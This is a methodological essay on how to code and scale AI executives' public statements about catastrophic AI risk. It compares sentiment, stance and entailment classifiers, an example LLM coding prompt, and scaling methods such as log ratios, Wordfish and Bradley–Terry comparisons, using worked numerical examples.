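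Word lists are better for the earlier step of finding the passages about AI. Saeri and colleagues searched company documents for 165 terms, from "machine learning" to "prompt injection", and passed every match to a language model. They matched "AI" only as a whole word, since those two letters also occur inside "said" and "maintain". The list should be too broad rather than too narrow, because the model can discard irrelevant passages but cannot recover ones that the search missed.

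### Sentiment

A sentiment dictionary gives each word a positive or negative value, and a sentence's score is the sum of its words' values. If the dictionary scores "delighted" and "brilliant" at +3, "right" at +1, "worry" and "wrong" at −2, and "kill" at −3, Altman's sentence gets −4 and Amodei's gets +1. The invented sentence also gets +1, so an explicit warning of extinction gets the same score as a reassurance.

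The error arises because the speaker is delighted about the colleagues but is warning about AI. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives a similar example: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" expresses opposition to Trump in a happy tone. A negative tone can also mislead. A sentiment score for LeCun's "complete B.S." would make him look alarmed about the danger he was dismissing.

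Carefully drafted prose causes a different problem, because a text can take a clear stance without any emotional language, as *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) shows. Even activist sources contain mostly neutral text, according to *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026), because much of it reports events. Essays and testimony that lawyers have reviewed are likely to be even more neutral in tone.

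The political scientists Samuel Bestvater and Burt Monroe measured how closely tone matched stance in tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the US Supreme Court. They labelled the tweets for tone and for whether the writer supported him. Both sides were angry, his supporters about the accusations against him and his opponents about the prospect of his confirmation. The correlation between tone and stance was only 0.03.

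Bestvater and Monroe then trained a language model to recognise tone. It scored 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, but it did little better than chance at identifying Kavanaugh's supporters. The same kind of model trained on stance labels scored 0.94 at that task. A more accurate sentiment classifier would not have solved the problem, because it would still have measured tone instead of stance.

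The mistake also distorted their later analysis. Conservatives were far more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, but that difference disappeared when tone was used to measure support. In another of their datasets, survey answers about Donald Trump, tone and stance correlated at 0.51 and the distortion was smaller. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for executives' statements on AI, so a researcher who wants to use sentiment would first have to measure it. Tone is still worth recording for its own sake, for example to find out whether Altman's statements have become more cheerful overall.

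### Stance

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) labels stance as in favour, against or neutral. Even a small change in the proposition can reverse the label. The roboticist Sergey Levine, for example, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that current AI risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems being too capable. The language models that Koçak and colleagues used labelled this view optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about the safety and reliability of AI systems. Of the 1,047 conclusions that the models assigned to more than one topic, 174 received different attitude labels on different topics.

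Entailment models are classifiers that can test a text against any proposition. The researcher writes a hypothesis, such as "The speaker says that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe", and gives it to the model with a claim. The model estimates separate probabilities that the claim supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. It has learned these relationships from large collections of sentence pairs that people labelled, so the researcher can introduce a new hypothesis without retraining the model.

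The invented sentence clearly supports the hypothesis. Altman's is harder to classify because it is unclear whether "quite wrong" amounts to a catastrophe, so "neither" would be a reasonable answer. Amodei's sentence shows a flaw in the hypothesis. A very small risk is still a risk, so "supports" is logically correct, but the codebook's label for this position is "minimises". A second hypothesis, "The speaker says that the risk of catastrophe is small or manageable", solves the problem because only Amodei's sentence supports it.

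The wording of a hypothesis matters as much as the wording of a survey question. None of the three sentences would count as support if the hypothesis used "will cause" instead of "could cause". Researchers should settle the wording on practice statements, then try a few paraphrases to see whether the results hold. They should also include the sentences before each claim, because the model can't resolve "them" without that context.

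The alternative is to train a classifier on hand-labelled examples of the texts under study. Central banks are a good precedent because their officials choose words at least as carefully as company heads do. In *Trillion Dollar Words* (2023), Agam Shah, Suvan Paturi and Sudheer Chava labelled sentences from the Federal Reserve's minutes, speeches and press conferences as hawkish (pointing towards higher interest rates), dovish (pointing towards lower ones) or neutral. Officials often put opposing signals in one sentence, so the researchers split sentences at words such as "but" and "although". Classifiers trained on the labelled text outperformed a set of word-matching rules.

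Climate reporting offers another precedent, which Saeri and colleagues cite. In 2021, David Friederich and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 120 hand-annotated annual reports to recognise five types of climate risk. They then applied it to 20 years of reports from 337 European companies and found that disclosure had increased. The classifier detects whether a company mentions a risk, not how serious the company says it is, so it resembles the codebook's catastrophic risk field more than its position field.

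It is hard to train a classifier on statements from only ten executives, partly because outright denials may number only a few dozen. The classifier may also learn to recognise speakers instead of positions. If most of the warnings in the training data come from Amodei, it could code statements as warnings because they contain his favourite phrases. Researchers can test for this by training the classifier without one executive's statements and checking how well it codes them.

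### An example prompt

An LLM coder can work from the written codebook without separate training for each field. The prompt below covers the five fields, and the researcher's software fills in the parts in curly brackets.

```text
TASK
Apply the codebook to one claim from a public statement about AI.
Code only the CLAIM. Use the QUESTION and CONTEXT only to work out
what the claim refers to. Do not use outside knowledge of the speaker
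or guess at private beliefs.

CODEBOOK
1. catastrophic_risk: is the claim about AI causing mass deaths,
   loss of human control or society-wide breakdown?
   named: the claim, or text it refers to, identifies the catastrophe
   unspecified: AI could turn out very badly, but the text does not
     say how
   no: anything else, including legal, privacy and business risks
   If "no", enter "n/a" for position, probability and commitment.

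2. position on "Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe":
   affirms: presents catastrophe as a real possibility
   minimises: accepts the risk but calls it small, distant or
     manageable
   denies: rejects the risk
   none: mentions the risk without taking a position

3. probability: copy any figure the speaker gives for the chance of
   catastrophe, with the event and the deadline. Otherwise enter null.
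   Never convert words such as "likely" into figures.

4. commitment:
   firm: asserts the claim outright
   qualified: uses a modal verb, condition, vague quantity or
     expression of worry
   distanced: attributes the claim to others without endorsing it
   Ignore "I think" and "I believe".

5. action: list any call for or against regulation, outside checks,
   slowing or stopping. Otherwise enter "none".
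   Code this field for every claim.

If two values fit equally well, enter "can't tell".

OUTPUT
Return only JSON, with the keys in this order:
{"evidence": "...", "hedges": ["..."], "catastrophic_risk": "...",
 "position": "...", "probability": null, "commitment": "...",
 "action": "..."}
For "evidence", copy the exact words from the CLAIM that best support
your codes. For "hedges", copy every hedging phrase exactly.

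QUESTION: {the interviewer's question, or "none"}
CONTEXT: {the paragraphs around the claim}
CLAIM: {the claim}
```

For Amodei's sentence, a correct answer would look like this:

```text
{"evidence": "we can make them very small",
 "hedges": ["with the right choices", "can", "very small"],
 "catastrophic_risk": "named", "position": "minimises",
 "probability": null, "commitment": "qualified", "action": "none"}
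```

The label "named" is correct only if the context includes enough earlier text to show which risks Amodei meant. With only the preceding sentence as context, the input would contain the word "risks" but not identify them, so the model should answer "unspecified".

The prompt requires the evidence first because a language model writes its answer in order, so its codes can build on the words it has just copied. A short program then checks that the quotation appears in the claim. If it doesn't, the model has altered the words, made them up or taken them from the interviewer, and a person should look at the case. The model can also quote correctly and still choose the wrong code. For example, it could accurately copy "disastrous" from Altman's 2025 testimony but wrongly label it a catastrophe. A reviewer who saw the quotation could spot that mistake in seconds.

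Researchers can add a few worked examples for difficult rules, preferably from statements outside the sample. Each claim should go to the model in a separate request so that its answer to one doesn't affect the next. Researchers should also remove the names of people and companies, partly because a model may classify statements by its own developer's leaders differently.

Koçak and colleagues developed their prompts over many rounds. In each round, they read the cases where two models disagreed and rewrote the instructions if the instructions had caused the disagreement. This method is efficient, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that both models make, so researchers should also read a random sample of cases where the models agree. The prompt should stay fixed once the final coding starts.

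### Choosing a model and keeping it fixed

The best way to choose a model is to run several on the same human-coded claims and compare their errors. General benchmark scores are a poor guide because a model that is good at mathematics may still classify "some chance, above zero" as a dismissal. Coding 1,200 claims five times takes only 6,000 short requests, so there is little reason to use a weaker model to save money.

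Companies update and retire their models, which can change a study's results partway through. Researchers should therefore "pin" the model by requesting a specific dated version, and use that version for all the coding. Koçak and colleagues list one of their models as "deepseek-chat", a general name that DeepSeek has moved from one model to the next, so someone repeating the study under that name might get a different model. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and rerun the study years later. For other models, they should at least save every raw answer, along with the prompt, settings and date.

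Even a fixed model can give different answers to the same prompt. The usual remedy was to set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. This is no longer always possible. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) report in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* that the setting has no effect on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and that OpenAI tells users to leave it out when a model's reasoning mode is on.

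Running each claim through the model several times shows how stable its code is. If the model codes Altman's sentence as "unspecified" in three runs and "no" in two, a person probably needs to decide. Taking the most common answer makes results more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. A model that gives a certain code in 70% of runs will give it in the majority of five runs about 84% of the time, whether that code is right or wrong.

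### How the rating scale changes the answer

A model can rate how much concern a statement expresses, for example from 0 to 10, instead of choosing a label. Researchers can then average these ratings to place executives on a scale. Jo and colleagues tested how much ratings depend on the numbers a model can choose from. They had five models rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

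Each model rated texts on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, allowed decimals or only whole numbers, and either included or excluded negative numbers. The researchers converted all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in just one of these features. On average, changing one feature moved a rating by about 0.10. It also moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic".

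Toxicity ratings were the least stable, with 29–40% of comments changing category, compared with 8–10% of film reviews. When decimals were allowed, about half of the comments fell in the most toxic third on scales with negative numbers, but only 12–22% did on scales without them. The models apparently used 0 to mean "not toxic" on both kinds of scale. But 0 is the midpoint of a scale from −5 to 5, so harmless comments were scored as moderately toxic.

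A rating of expressed concern could easily go wrong in the same way. Concern, like toxicity, runs from none to a great deal, while sentiment runs between two opposites. If a model rates a sentence about subscription prices 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, the score becomes 0.5 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and an executive who talks only about products will seem fairly worried. A scale from 0 to 10 avoids this but gives denials and irrelevant remarks the same score, so researchers should rate only claims about catastrophic risk and keep the position field to identify denials.

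Toxicity was the only concept in the study that runs from none to a great deal, so Jo and colleagues can't be sure that this is why it was so unstable. Some of the smaller shifts may be ordinary variation between runs, since the three open-weight models ran at settings that allow it. The effect of negative numbers on toxicity is too large and consistent for run-to-run variation to explain.

The instability was almost unchanged when the instructions included a rubric that described several aspects of each concept and asked for a rating on each. More reasoning reduced it only slightly. Researchers should therefore repeat their main analysis with at least one other scale. If Amodei scores higher than Altman on a 0 to 10 scale but not on a 1 to 5 scale, the study has not shown that he expresses more concern.

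### Arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast

Reconstructing arguments is harder for language models than labelling. Koçak and colleagues used models to reconstruct the arguments of Fridman's guests in episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026. For each guest, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models worked separately, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and wrote the final version. A program checked that every argument had the required structure and sent faulty ones back for repair.

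The arguments behind the 1,943 conclusions usually had four to seven premises. The models had to infer the unstated premises, which included 42.5% of the value judgements but less than 10% of the factual claims. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than other guests discussing the same topics. That could reflect their beliefs, their public role or whom Fridman invited.

Two doctoral students checked the arguments of thirty randomly chosen speakers. They first identified the arguments themselves, then reviewed the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and they had found others that the models missed. In June 2026, after the researchers produced new results, both students accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

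The improvement is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The students judged arguments that the models had already written, and people tend to accept a plausible answer more readily than they would come up with it themselves. The second round used the same thirty speakers, so it doesn't show how well the new version handles unfamiliar ones. The students also worked from the machine-written summaries, so they could not have noticed when a summary dropped a hedge. They did not check the optimistic and pessimistic labels, which matter most for measuring concern.

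The models' classifications need a human check even when the models agree. When the three models classified whether pairs of conclusions on existential risk contradicted each other, they all agreed on 86.4% of pairs. But about 82% of pairs were contradictions by the final count, and three models assigning that label at random at the same rate would all agree on about 56% of pairs. Corrected for chance, agreement is about 0.69, and even that is too high because GPT-4.1 received the other two models' answers before giving its own.

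### Human review in the study of large companies

Saeri and colleagues offer a better example of how to check labels. They checked GPT-5.2 on 500 passages. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual coders, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between coders.

A passage could have several risk-type labels, so the researchers measured agreement between two coders by dividing the number of labels both had used by the number at least one had used. If one chose "discrimination" and "fraud" and the other only "discrimination", the result would be 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between GPT-5.2 and a person, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between people. The model therefore agreed with the human coders about as much as they agreed with each other. But since the human coders disagreed fairly often, this is not strong evidence that the model's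 labels were right.

Leaving the final decisions to a person was sensible, because even rare errors by the model could mislabel many companies. The study had about 35 passages per company, and one passage was enough to count a company as acknowledging a risk. If the model wrongly detected a particular risk in 1% of passages, about 30% of the companies that never acknowledged that risk would appear to have done so. The reviewer could catch such errors by checking the labels against the supporting quotations and the original documents.

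Reviewing the model's quotations is better at removing false labels than at finding missed ones. A reviewer can quickly reject a bad quotation, but has no quotation to check when the model overlooks a risk. The study's finding that 32% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk could therefore be somewhat too high. A study of executives should have someone read a random sample of the sentences the model coded "no", since a missed warning would make an executive look less concerned than they are.

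Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design. Some funders of the research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are among the 200 companies in the study. Saeri and colleagues disclose both facts and state that no funder influenced how the data were collected, analysed or reported. They also published their data and code, so outsiders can check whether the reviewers treated the group's funders more leniently than other companies.

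## Placing executives on a scale of expressed concern

Once every claim has a label, a researcher can combine each executive's labels into a score on a scale from dismissing catastrophic AI risk to warning of it. Political scientists call a speaker's estimated position on such a scale an ideal point. Different formulas can rank the same executives differently, so researchers should choose the formula before they see the results.

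### Warnings and dismissals

The simplest score copies the Manifesto Project's left–right scale. The researcher subtracts dismissals from warnings and divides by everything coded:

Difference score = (W − D) ÷ N

W is the number of claims that affirm the risk, D is the number that minimise or deny it, and N is the total number of coded units, including those about other subjects.

Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, proposed a different score for party programmes, based on the natural logarithm of a ratio:

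Log ratio = log((W + 0.5) ÷ (D + 0.5))

The score is zero when warnings and dismissals are equal, and it has no upper or lower limit. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids dividing by zero and makes scores based on very few claims less extreme.

The table applies both formulas to two invented executives, Avery and Blake.

| | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Units coded | 400 | 8 |
| Warnings | 30 | 3 |
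| Dismissals | 10 | 1 |
| Difference score | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Log ratio | 1.07 | 0.85 |

Avery and Blake both warn three times for every dismissal, but Blake seems far more concerned on the difference score and Avery seems slightly more concerned on the log ratio. Avery's other 360 units, on topics such as products and hiring, count in N and so pull Avery's difference score towards zero. Blake has only four such units. The difference score therefore mixes expressed concern with salience.

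The log ratio does not include N. Without the added 0.5, both executives would score log 3, or 1.10. The adjustment lowers Blake's score more because half a claim is large relative to three warnings and one dismissal. The gap between 1.07 and 0.85 comes entirely from the small amount of text for Blake, so it is not evidence that Avery is more concerned.

Lowe and colleagues defend the logarithm by describing how readers notice change. If a party's programme has 50 sentences in favour of European integration and 20 against, one more sentence against it is barely noticeable. If the programme has 10 in favour and 4 against, one more is noticeable. They also considered (W − D) ÷ (W + D), which leaves out N too. However, this formula gives the maximum score to anyone who never dismisses the risk, whether they have issued five warnings or 500.

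The log ratio is also unreliable for these executives. An executive with 10 warnings and no dismissals scores 3.04. If the researcher doubles the sample and finds 20 warnings and still no dismissals, the score rises to 3.71, although the executive's position has not changed. Researchers should therefore draw similar numbers of risk claims from each executive where they can, and give little weight to differences between very high scores.

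Salience needs a separate measure. Lowe and colleagues use log((W + D + 1) ÷ N), which gives −2.28 for Avery and −0.47 for Blake, but plain percentages (10% and 50%) are easier to read. Salience uses only the first draw of sentences in the sampling plan, while the log ratio can use both draws.

Counting "minimises" and "denies" together in the log ratio gives Amodei's "we can make them very small" the same weight as LeCun's "complete B.S.", so a second ratio that counts only denials as dismissals would be useful. A score of zero is not a neutral position, as Lowe and colleagues point out for political parties. If nearly every executive warns more often than they dismiss, someone who scores zero is among the least concerned in the group.

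### Wordscores and Wordfish

Two older methods need no codebook because they work from word frequencies. Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, introduced Wordscores, which starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher already knows:

Word score = sum over reference texts of P(text | word) × the text's position

New text's score = sum over words of the word's share of the text × its word score

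P(text | word) is the probability that someone who sees the word is reading a given reference text. Suppose the reference texts are an alarmed essay, placed at +1, and a dismissive earnings call, placed at −1. If "catastrophe" appears four times per thousand words in the essay and once per thousand in the call, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the word's score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

"Revenue" and "quarter" appear almost only in the call, so they score close to −1. Any new earnings call will be full of these words and will look dismissive, even if the executive uses it to warn of extinction. The scale would mostly show which venue each text came from.

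Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, developed for German parties, does without reference texts. It treats the number of times a word appears in a document as a Poisson variable, a standard model for counts, with expected value λ:

log λ = α + ψ + βθ

Here α adjusts for the document's length and ψ for how common the word is. The document's position is θ, and β is how strongly use of the word depends on that position. If β is 0.5, the word appears about 2.7 times as often in a document two points further up the scale. The software searches for the values that best reproduce all the word counts.

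In *austin*, the manual for a software package that runs both methods, Lowe says they rest on "heroic assumptions about language generation". One is that documents differ along a single dimension. Another is that, given a document's position, the use of one word doesn't depend on the use of any other.

Wordfish places speakers on whichever scale best accounts for differences in their vocabulary, and nothing in its formula refers to AI risk. Among the heads of AI companies, the scale could easily run from research to products. Hassabis often talks about proteins, Zuckerberg about smart glasses and Musk about rockets. A researcher who found Hassabis at one end of the scale and labelled that end "concerned" might have measured only how much he talks about biology.

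Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, uses the question "What do y'all think about Biden?" to illustrate the problem. The question expresses no opinion, but "y'all" is more common in the American South, where opinions of Joe Biden tend to be lower. A word-based method could therefore treat "y'all" as a sign of hostility to him.

The methods do work on some texts. *Computers, coders, and voters* (Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues, 2015) tested both on 254 party manifestos and compared the resulting party rankings with those of experts.

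| Manifestos | Average length | Wordscores: correlation with experts | Wordfish: correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 1,232 words | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| German | 10,306 words | 0.8 | 0.7 |

When Hjorth and colleagues cut the German manifestos to the length of the Danish ones by sampling words, Wordfish's advantage on German texts fell by roughly half. They attributed the other half to the more ideological language of German parties. An hour-long interview with an executive may be long enough for Wordfish, but a set of 25 posts isn't, and executives don't have the distinct political vocabularies of socialists and conservatives.

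A researcher could partly address this problem by scaling each type of venue separately and then combining the results. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) did this for legislative debates using Wordfish, relying on the many legislators who speak in more than one debate. But only about four of the ten executives hold earnings calls, and Hassabis will probably mention biology wherever he speaks, so word-based scales are a poor measure of concern for this group.

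### Treating stances as survey answers

Statistical scaling can also start from labels. Däubler and Benoit, in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, applied a variant of Wordfish to the categories that human coders had given to party manifestos. Burnham's method, Semantic Scaling, uses an entailment model to test each document against statements such as "The author of this text supports Republicans". It then treats the results like answers to a survey, using an item-response model, the kind of model that testing organisations use to score exams:

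Number of documents expressing a stance ~ Binomial(n, p)

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = δ + αθ

Each of a person's n documents has probability p of expressing the stance. The person's position is θ. How common the stance is overall depends on δ, and its discrimination, α, is how sharply it separates people at different positions.

With invented values of δ = −3 and α = 1, an executive at θ = 1 would express the stance "AI could escape human control" in 12% of documents, and one at θ = −1 would express it in 2%. For "AI will help cure diseases", with δ = 0 and α = 0.1, the figures would be 52% and 48%, so statements about cures would barely affect anyone's score. The model estimates each stance's weight, α, from the data, whereas the log ratio gives every warning the same weight.

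In Burnham's main version, n counts all of a person's documents, so an executive who talks about risk more often will also seem more concerned. The difference score has the same flaw. Burnham also gives a version in which n counts only documents on the relevant topic, which suits executives better because interviewers have so much influence over what they talk about.

The scale can also come out upside down, because reversing the sign of every θ and every α leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers can prevent this by requiring α to be positive for an obvious warning.

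Burnham's scores for members of the US Congress closely matched the standard scale based on their votes. That is encouraging, but Congress has 535 voting members, while a study of ten executives has to estimate each stance's discrimination from only ten positions, which are themselves unknown. If Musk alone keeps using a particular argument, the model may treat it as a mark of high concern because he scores high on other stances. Item-response scaling is probably worth trying here only with a few broad stances, and as a check on the log ratio. The stances should leave out calls for slower development, which belong in the action field.

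### Comparing statements in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two statements expresses more concern than to give each one a number. In *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, Wu, Tucker and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to judge which of two tweets was more hostile towards a political party. The model first answered set questions about each tweet, such as which party it was about, and then compared both the tweets and the answers.

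Wu and colleagues turned the results into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works like a ranking of sports teams:

log(odds that i beats j) = λᵢ − λⱼ

Suppose a researcher repeatedly draws one risk statement at random from each of two executives, removes the names, and asks which statement expresses more concern. The executive whose statement is picked "beats" the other, and λ is an executive's score. The researcher compares each pair of three invented executives, Avery, Blake and Casey, 30 times.

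| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Avery against Blake | 20–10 |
| Blake against Casey | 20–10 |
| Avery against Casey | 24–6 |

Avery's odds against Blake are 2 to 1, and so are Blake's against Casey. The model multiplies these odds to predict 4 to 1 for Avery against Casey, which matches the 24–6 result. With Casey's score set at zero, Blake's is log 2, or 0.69, and Avery's is log 4, or 1.39. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Avery and Blake runs from about 0.06 to 1.33, so it barely excludes zero even with 90 comparisons.

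If Avery and Casey had instead finished 15–15, no set of scores could reproduce all three results. The best fit would give Avery a 61% chance of beating Casey, even though Avery won only half of their comparisons. Results like these can arise by chance, or because the judge is comparing different things in different pairs, such as the severity of a danger in one and its likelihood in another.

Wu and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side. Researchers should run each comparison in both orders, because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first. The sampling plan's 1,200 or so claims would make about 720,000 possible pairs, but a sample of these is enough. With 20 comparisons per claim, the total is 12,000 pairs.

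Bradley–Terry scores are only relative. If all ten executives became less worried between 2023 and 2026, separate scales for the two years could look identical. To detect the change, the researcher has to pool statements from both years and compare them with one another.

### Ask-and-average

The most direct method is to ask a language model to place a text on a numerical scale. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) gave models one sentence or tweet at a time and asked them to place it between 0 ("Extremely left") and 100 ("Extremely right"). The models could answer "NA" if the text had no political content. Le Mens and Gallego averaged the numbers for each document or politician, leaving out the NAs.

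The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with scores derived from experts, crowd workers or votes. The tests covered American tweets, British manifestos and speeches to the European Parliament in ten languages. For single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human coders.

For executives, the model would rate how much concern about catastrophic AI risk a statement expresses and return NA for statements about anything else. Suppose it rates two of an executive's ten sentences 8, rates two more 2, and returns NA for the other six. The average is 5 if the researcher leaves out the NAs. If the researcher enters them as zeros, the average falls to 2, and the score again mixes concern with salience.

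Averaging also hides how much the ratings vary. An executive whose every sentence is rated 5 can get the same score as one who alternates between alarm and reassurance, so the researcher should publish the distribution of ratings too.

A researcher could more quickly ask a model how concerned Sam Altman is about AI. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, tried a similar approach with American senators. To their surprise, GPT-3.5's scores for named senators closely matched scales based on votes and campaign donations.

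O'Hagan and Schein then had the model score the senators' tweets. For Democrats, the tweet scores agreed with the scores for the named senators, but for Republicans the two agreed only after they told the model to write out its reasoning before giving a number. A model can therefore score a person differently from that person's words, and the gap can be larger for one group than for another.

When a model is asked about a named executive, its answer draws on whatever it learned in training, including news coverage, other people's opinions and the executive's reputation. Nobody can trace the answer to particular statements or restrict it to 2025. It may also miss anything the executive said after the model's training ended. If the model is given a text to score instead, the score can still reflect the speaker's reputation if the model recognises the speaker, but the researcher knows which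 words the model was rating.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used language models to score political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. In a pilot, one model scored the same parties again from cited documents, and its scores changed more than switching models would have changed them.

### How good the numbers are

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared direct scoring with paired comparisons on three sets of texts: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, campaign advertisements attacking opponents, and statements by members of Congress that ranged from fact-finding to grandstanding. People had already compared the texts in pairs, so Licht and colleagues could check the models against human scores.

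Models prompted to score texts from 1 to 9 tended to use only a few values for most of their scores. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Such scores may still put texts in roughly the right order, but the distances between them mean little. Paired comparisons gave better results than this kind of scoring.

Direct scoring matched or beat paired comparisons when it used a weighted average of the model's possible answers instead of the single answer the model wrote. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer before writing one, and these probabilities serve as the weights. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to 6, 30% to 7 and 10% to 8, its plain answer is 6 but its weighted score is 6.5. This method works best with open-weight models, because companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of the probabilities. Paired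 comparisons are the better choice for closed models.

Accuracy depended heavily on the concept. The best prompted models reached a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human scores for attack advertisements but only 0.66 for grandstanding. A small model trained on all the available grandstanding comparisons reached 0.78. Expressed concern may be closer to grandstanding in difficulty, since both require judging how a speaker frames a point. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a quick plot of how often a model uses each number will show whether its scores cluster around a few values.

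Labelling sentences and then counting the labels remains competitive with more elaborate designs. Golub and Padó (2026), in *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling*, trained models on 1,005 manifestos to reproduce the Manifesto Project coders' left–right scores, then tested them on 147 later manifestos.

| Method | Rank correlation with the coders' scores |
|---|---|
| Label each sentence, then count | 0.88 |
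| Predict a score for each long passage, then average | 0.84 |
| Small language model labelling sentences without training | 0.67 |

The training data contained over a million labelled sentences, far more than anyone will have for AI executives. The untrained model was small and used a single basic prompt, so its result is a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

Both trained methods made an error that is more relevant here, which is that their scores were usually on the correct side of zero but too close to it. In the best case, a real gap of 0.50 between two parties would have appeared as about 0.39. Random mistakes by human coders shrink scores in the same way. Golub and Padó also tried predicting economic and cultural positions together, expecting each to help predict the other, but found no improvement.

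### Using several models as a panel

A researcher can treat each model as one expert on a panel. Gara had nine models from eight laboratories place 80 parties on up to 16 scales from −10 to 10, and took the median score so that one misreading could not move the result. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 (interval) and 0.87 (ordinal).

However, the models learned from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes. Gara points out that adding more models trained on that data would not reveal these mistakes.

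The disagreements were often more informative. On support for the existing political order, five models placed Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Syria's government and then took power, at −9 or −10. The other four placed it between +7 and +8. The models did not differ on the facts, but some scored the group against the old order and others against the new one. A score near zero would have been wrong on either reading, so Gara reports a range when models differ this much. Scores for an executive's concern over "AI" could split in the same way if some models applied the term to the technology in general and others to the executive's own products.

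*How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) comes closest to what a study of executives would do. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. Each model rated a sentence's position from 0 to 5 and its salience from 0 to 10, separately for environmental protection and climate change. The models saw the parties' names but were instructed to ignore them.

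Corti and Siraj averaged the ratings for each manifesto and compared the averages for 25 parties with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on policy scales.

| | Environmental protection | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with experts (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.61 to 0.92) | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.94) |
| Average excess over experts' scores, on the 0–5 scale | 0.74 | 0.83 |
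| Correlation of salience with experts' ratings | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The panel put the parties in nearly the right order but rated them greener than the experts did. Corti and Siraj's main explanation is that manifestos contain promises, while experts also judge conduct. This is plausible, and executives may likewise sound more worried in speeches than their companies' behaviour suggests. But it can't fully explain the gap, because the three models read the same sentences and still differed. On environmental protection, Claude's score exceeded the experts' by 0.48, while the other two models' scores each exceeded it by 0.87. Researchers can therefore use such scores to compare executives with one another, but a score of 4.1 out of 5 has no clear meaning by itself.

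The models also differed in which sentences they classified as relevant. GPT-4o classified about 4% of sentences as being about the environment or climate, compared with 23% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. For the German satirical party Die PARTEI, each model scored only one or two of 43 sentences, which produced the largest disagreement in the study. Scores for an executive who rarely mentions catastrophe would have the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by first deciding which claims are about catastrophic risk and then having every model score those claims.

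Errors tended to be larger for parties on which the models disagreed more, but the correlations were only 0.36 and 0.43. When models disagree about an executive, that is a good reason to reread the executive's statements, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the score is right.

### Ten speakers on one scale

Ten executives are very few for any of these methods. They form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would make about two pairs appear to differ even if all ten executives were equally concerned. Checks against outside judgements are also imprecise. With ten speakers instead of 25, a rank correlation of 0.82 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95.

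Concern about AI may also not fit on a single scale. If one executive warns only about humans losing control of AI and dismisses the danger of concentrated power, and another does the reverse, both could score zero on a combined scale even though they disagree about both risks. Corti and Siraj found a milder case in the AfD, a German radical-right party, which scored 1.65 on environmental protection and 0.29 on climate change.

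The codebook records the kind of catastrophe, so researchers can calculate a separate log ratio for each kind. If the separate scores put the executives in a similar order, combining them does little harm. Separate scores are less precise because each uses fewer claims. The sampling plan yields an average of 120 catastrophic risk claims per executive, or about 40 for each of three kinds, and the quieter executives will have far fewer.

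Every score needs an interval. For the log ratio, Lowe and colleagues give this approximation:

95% interval = log ratio ± 1.96 × √(1 ÷ (W + 0.5) + 1 ÷ (D + 0.5))

Avery's score of 1.07 has an interval of 0.37 to 1.77. The formula needs at least about ten warnings and dismissals in total, and Blake has only four. For small counts, Lowe and colleagues recommend repeatedly resampling the coded units, which gives Blake an interval of about −0.85 to 2.20. Blake's text is too short to show whether he warns more than he dismisses.

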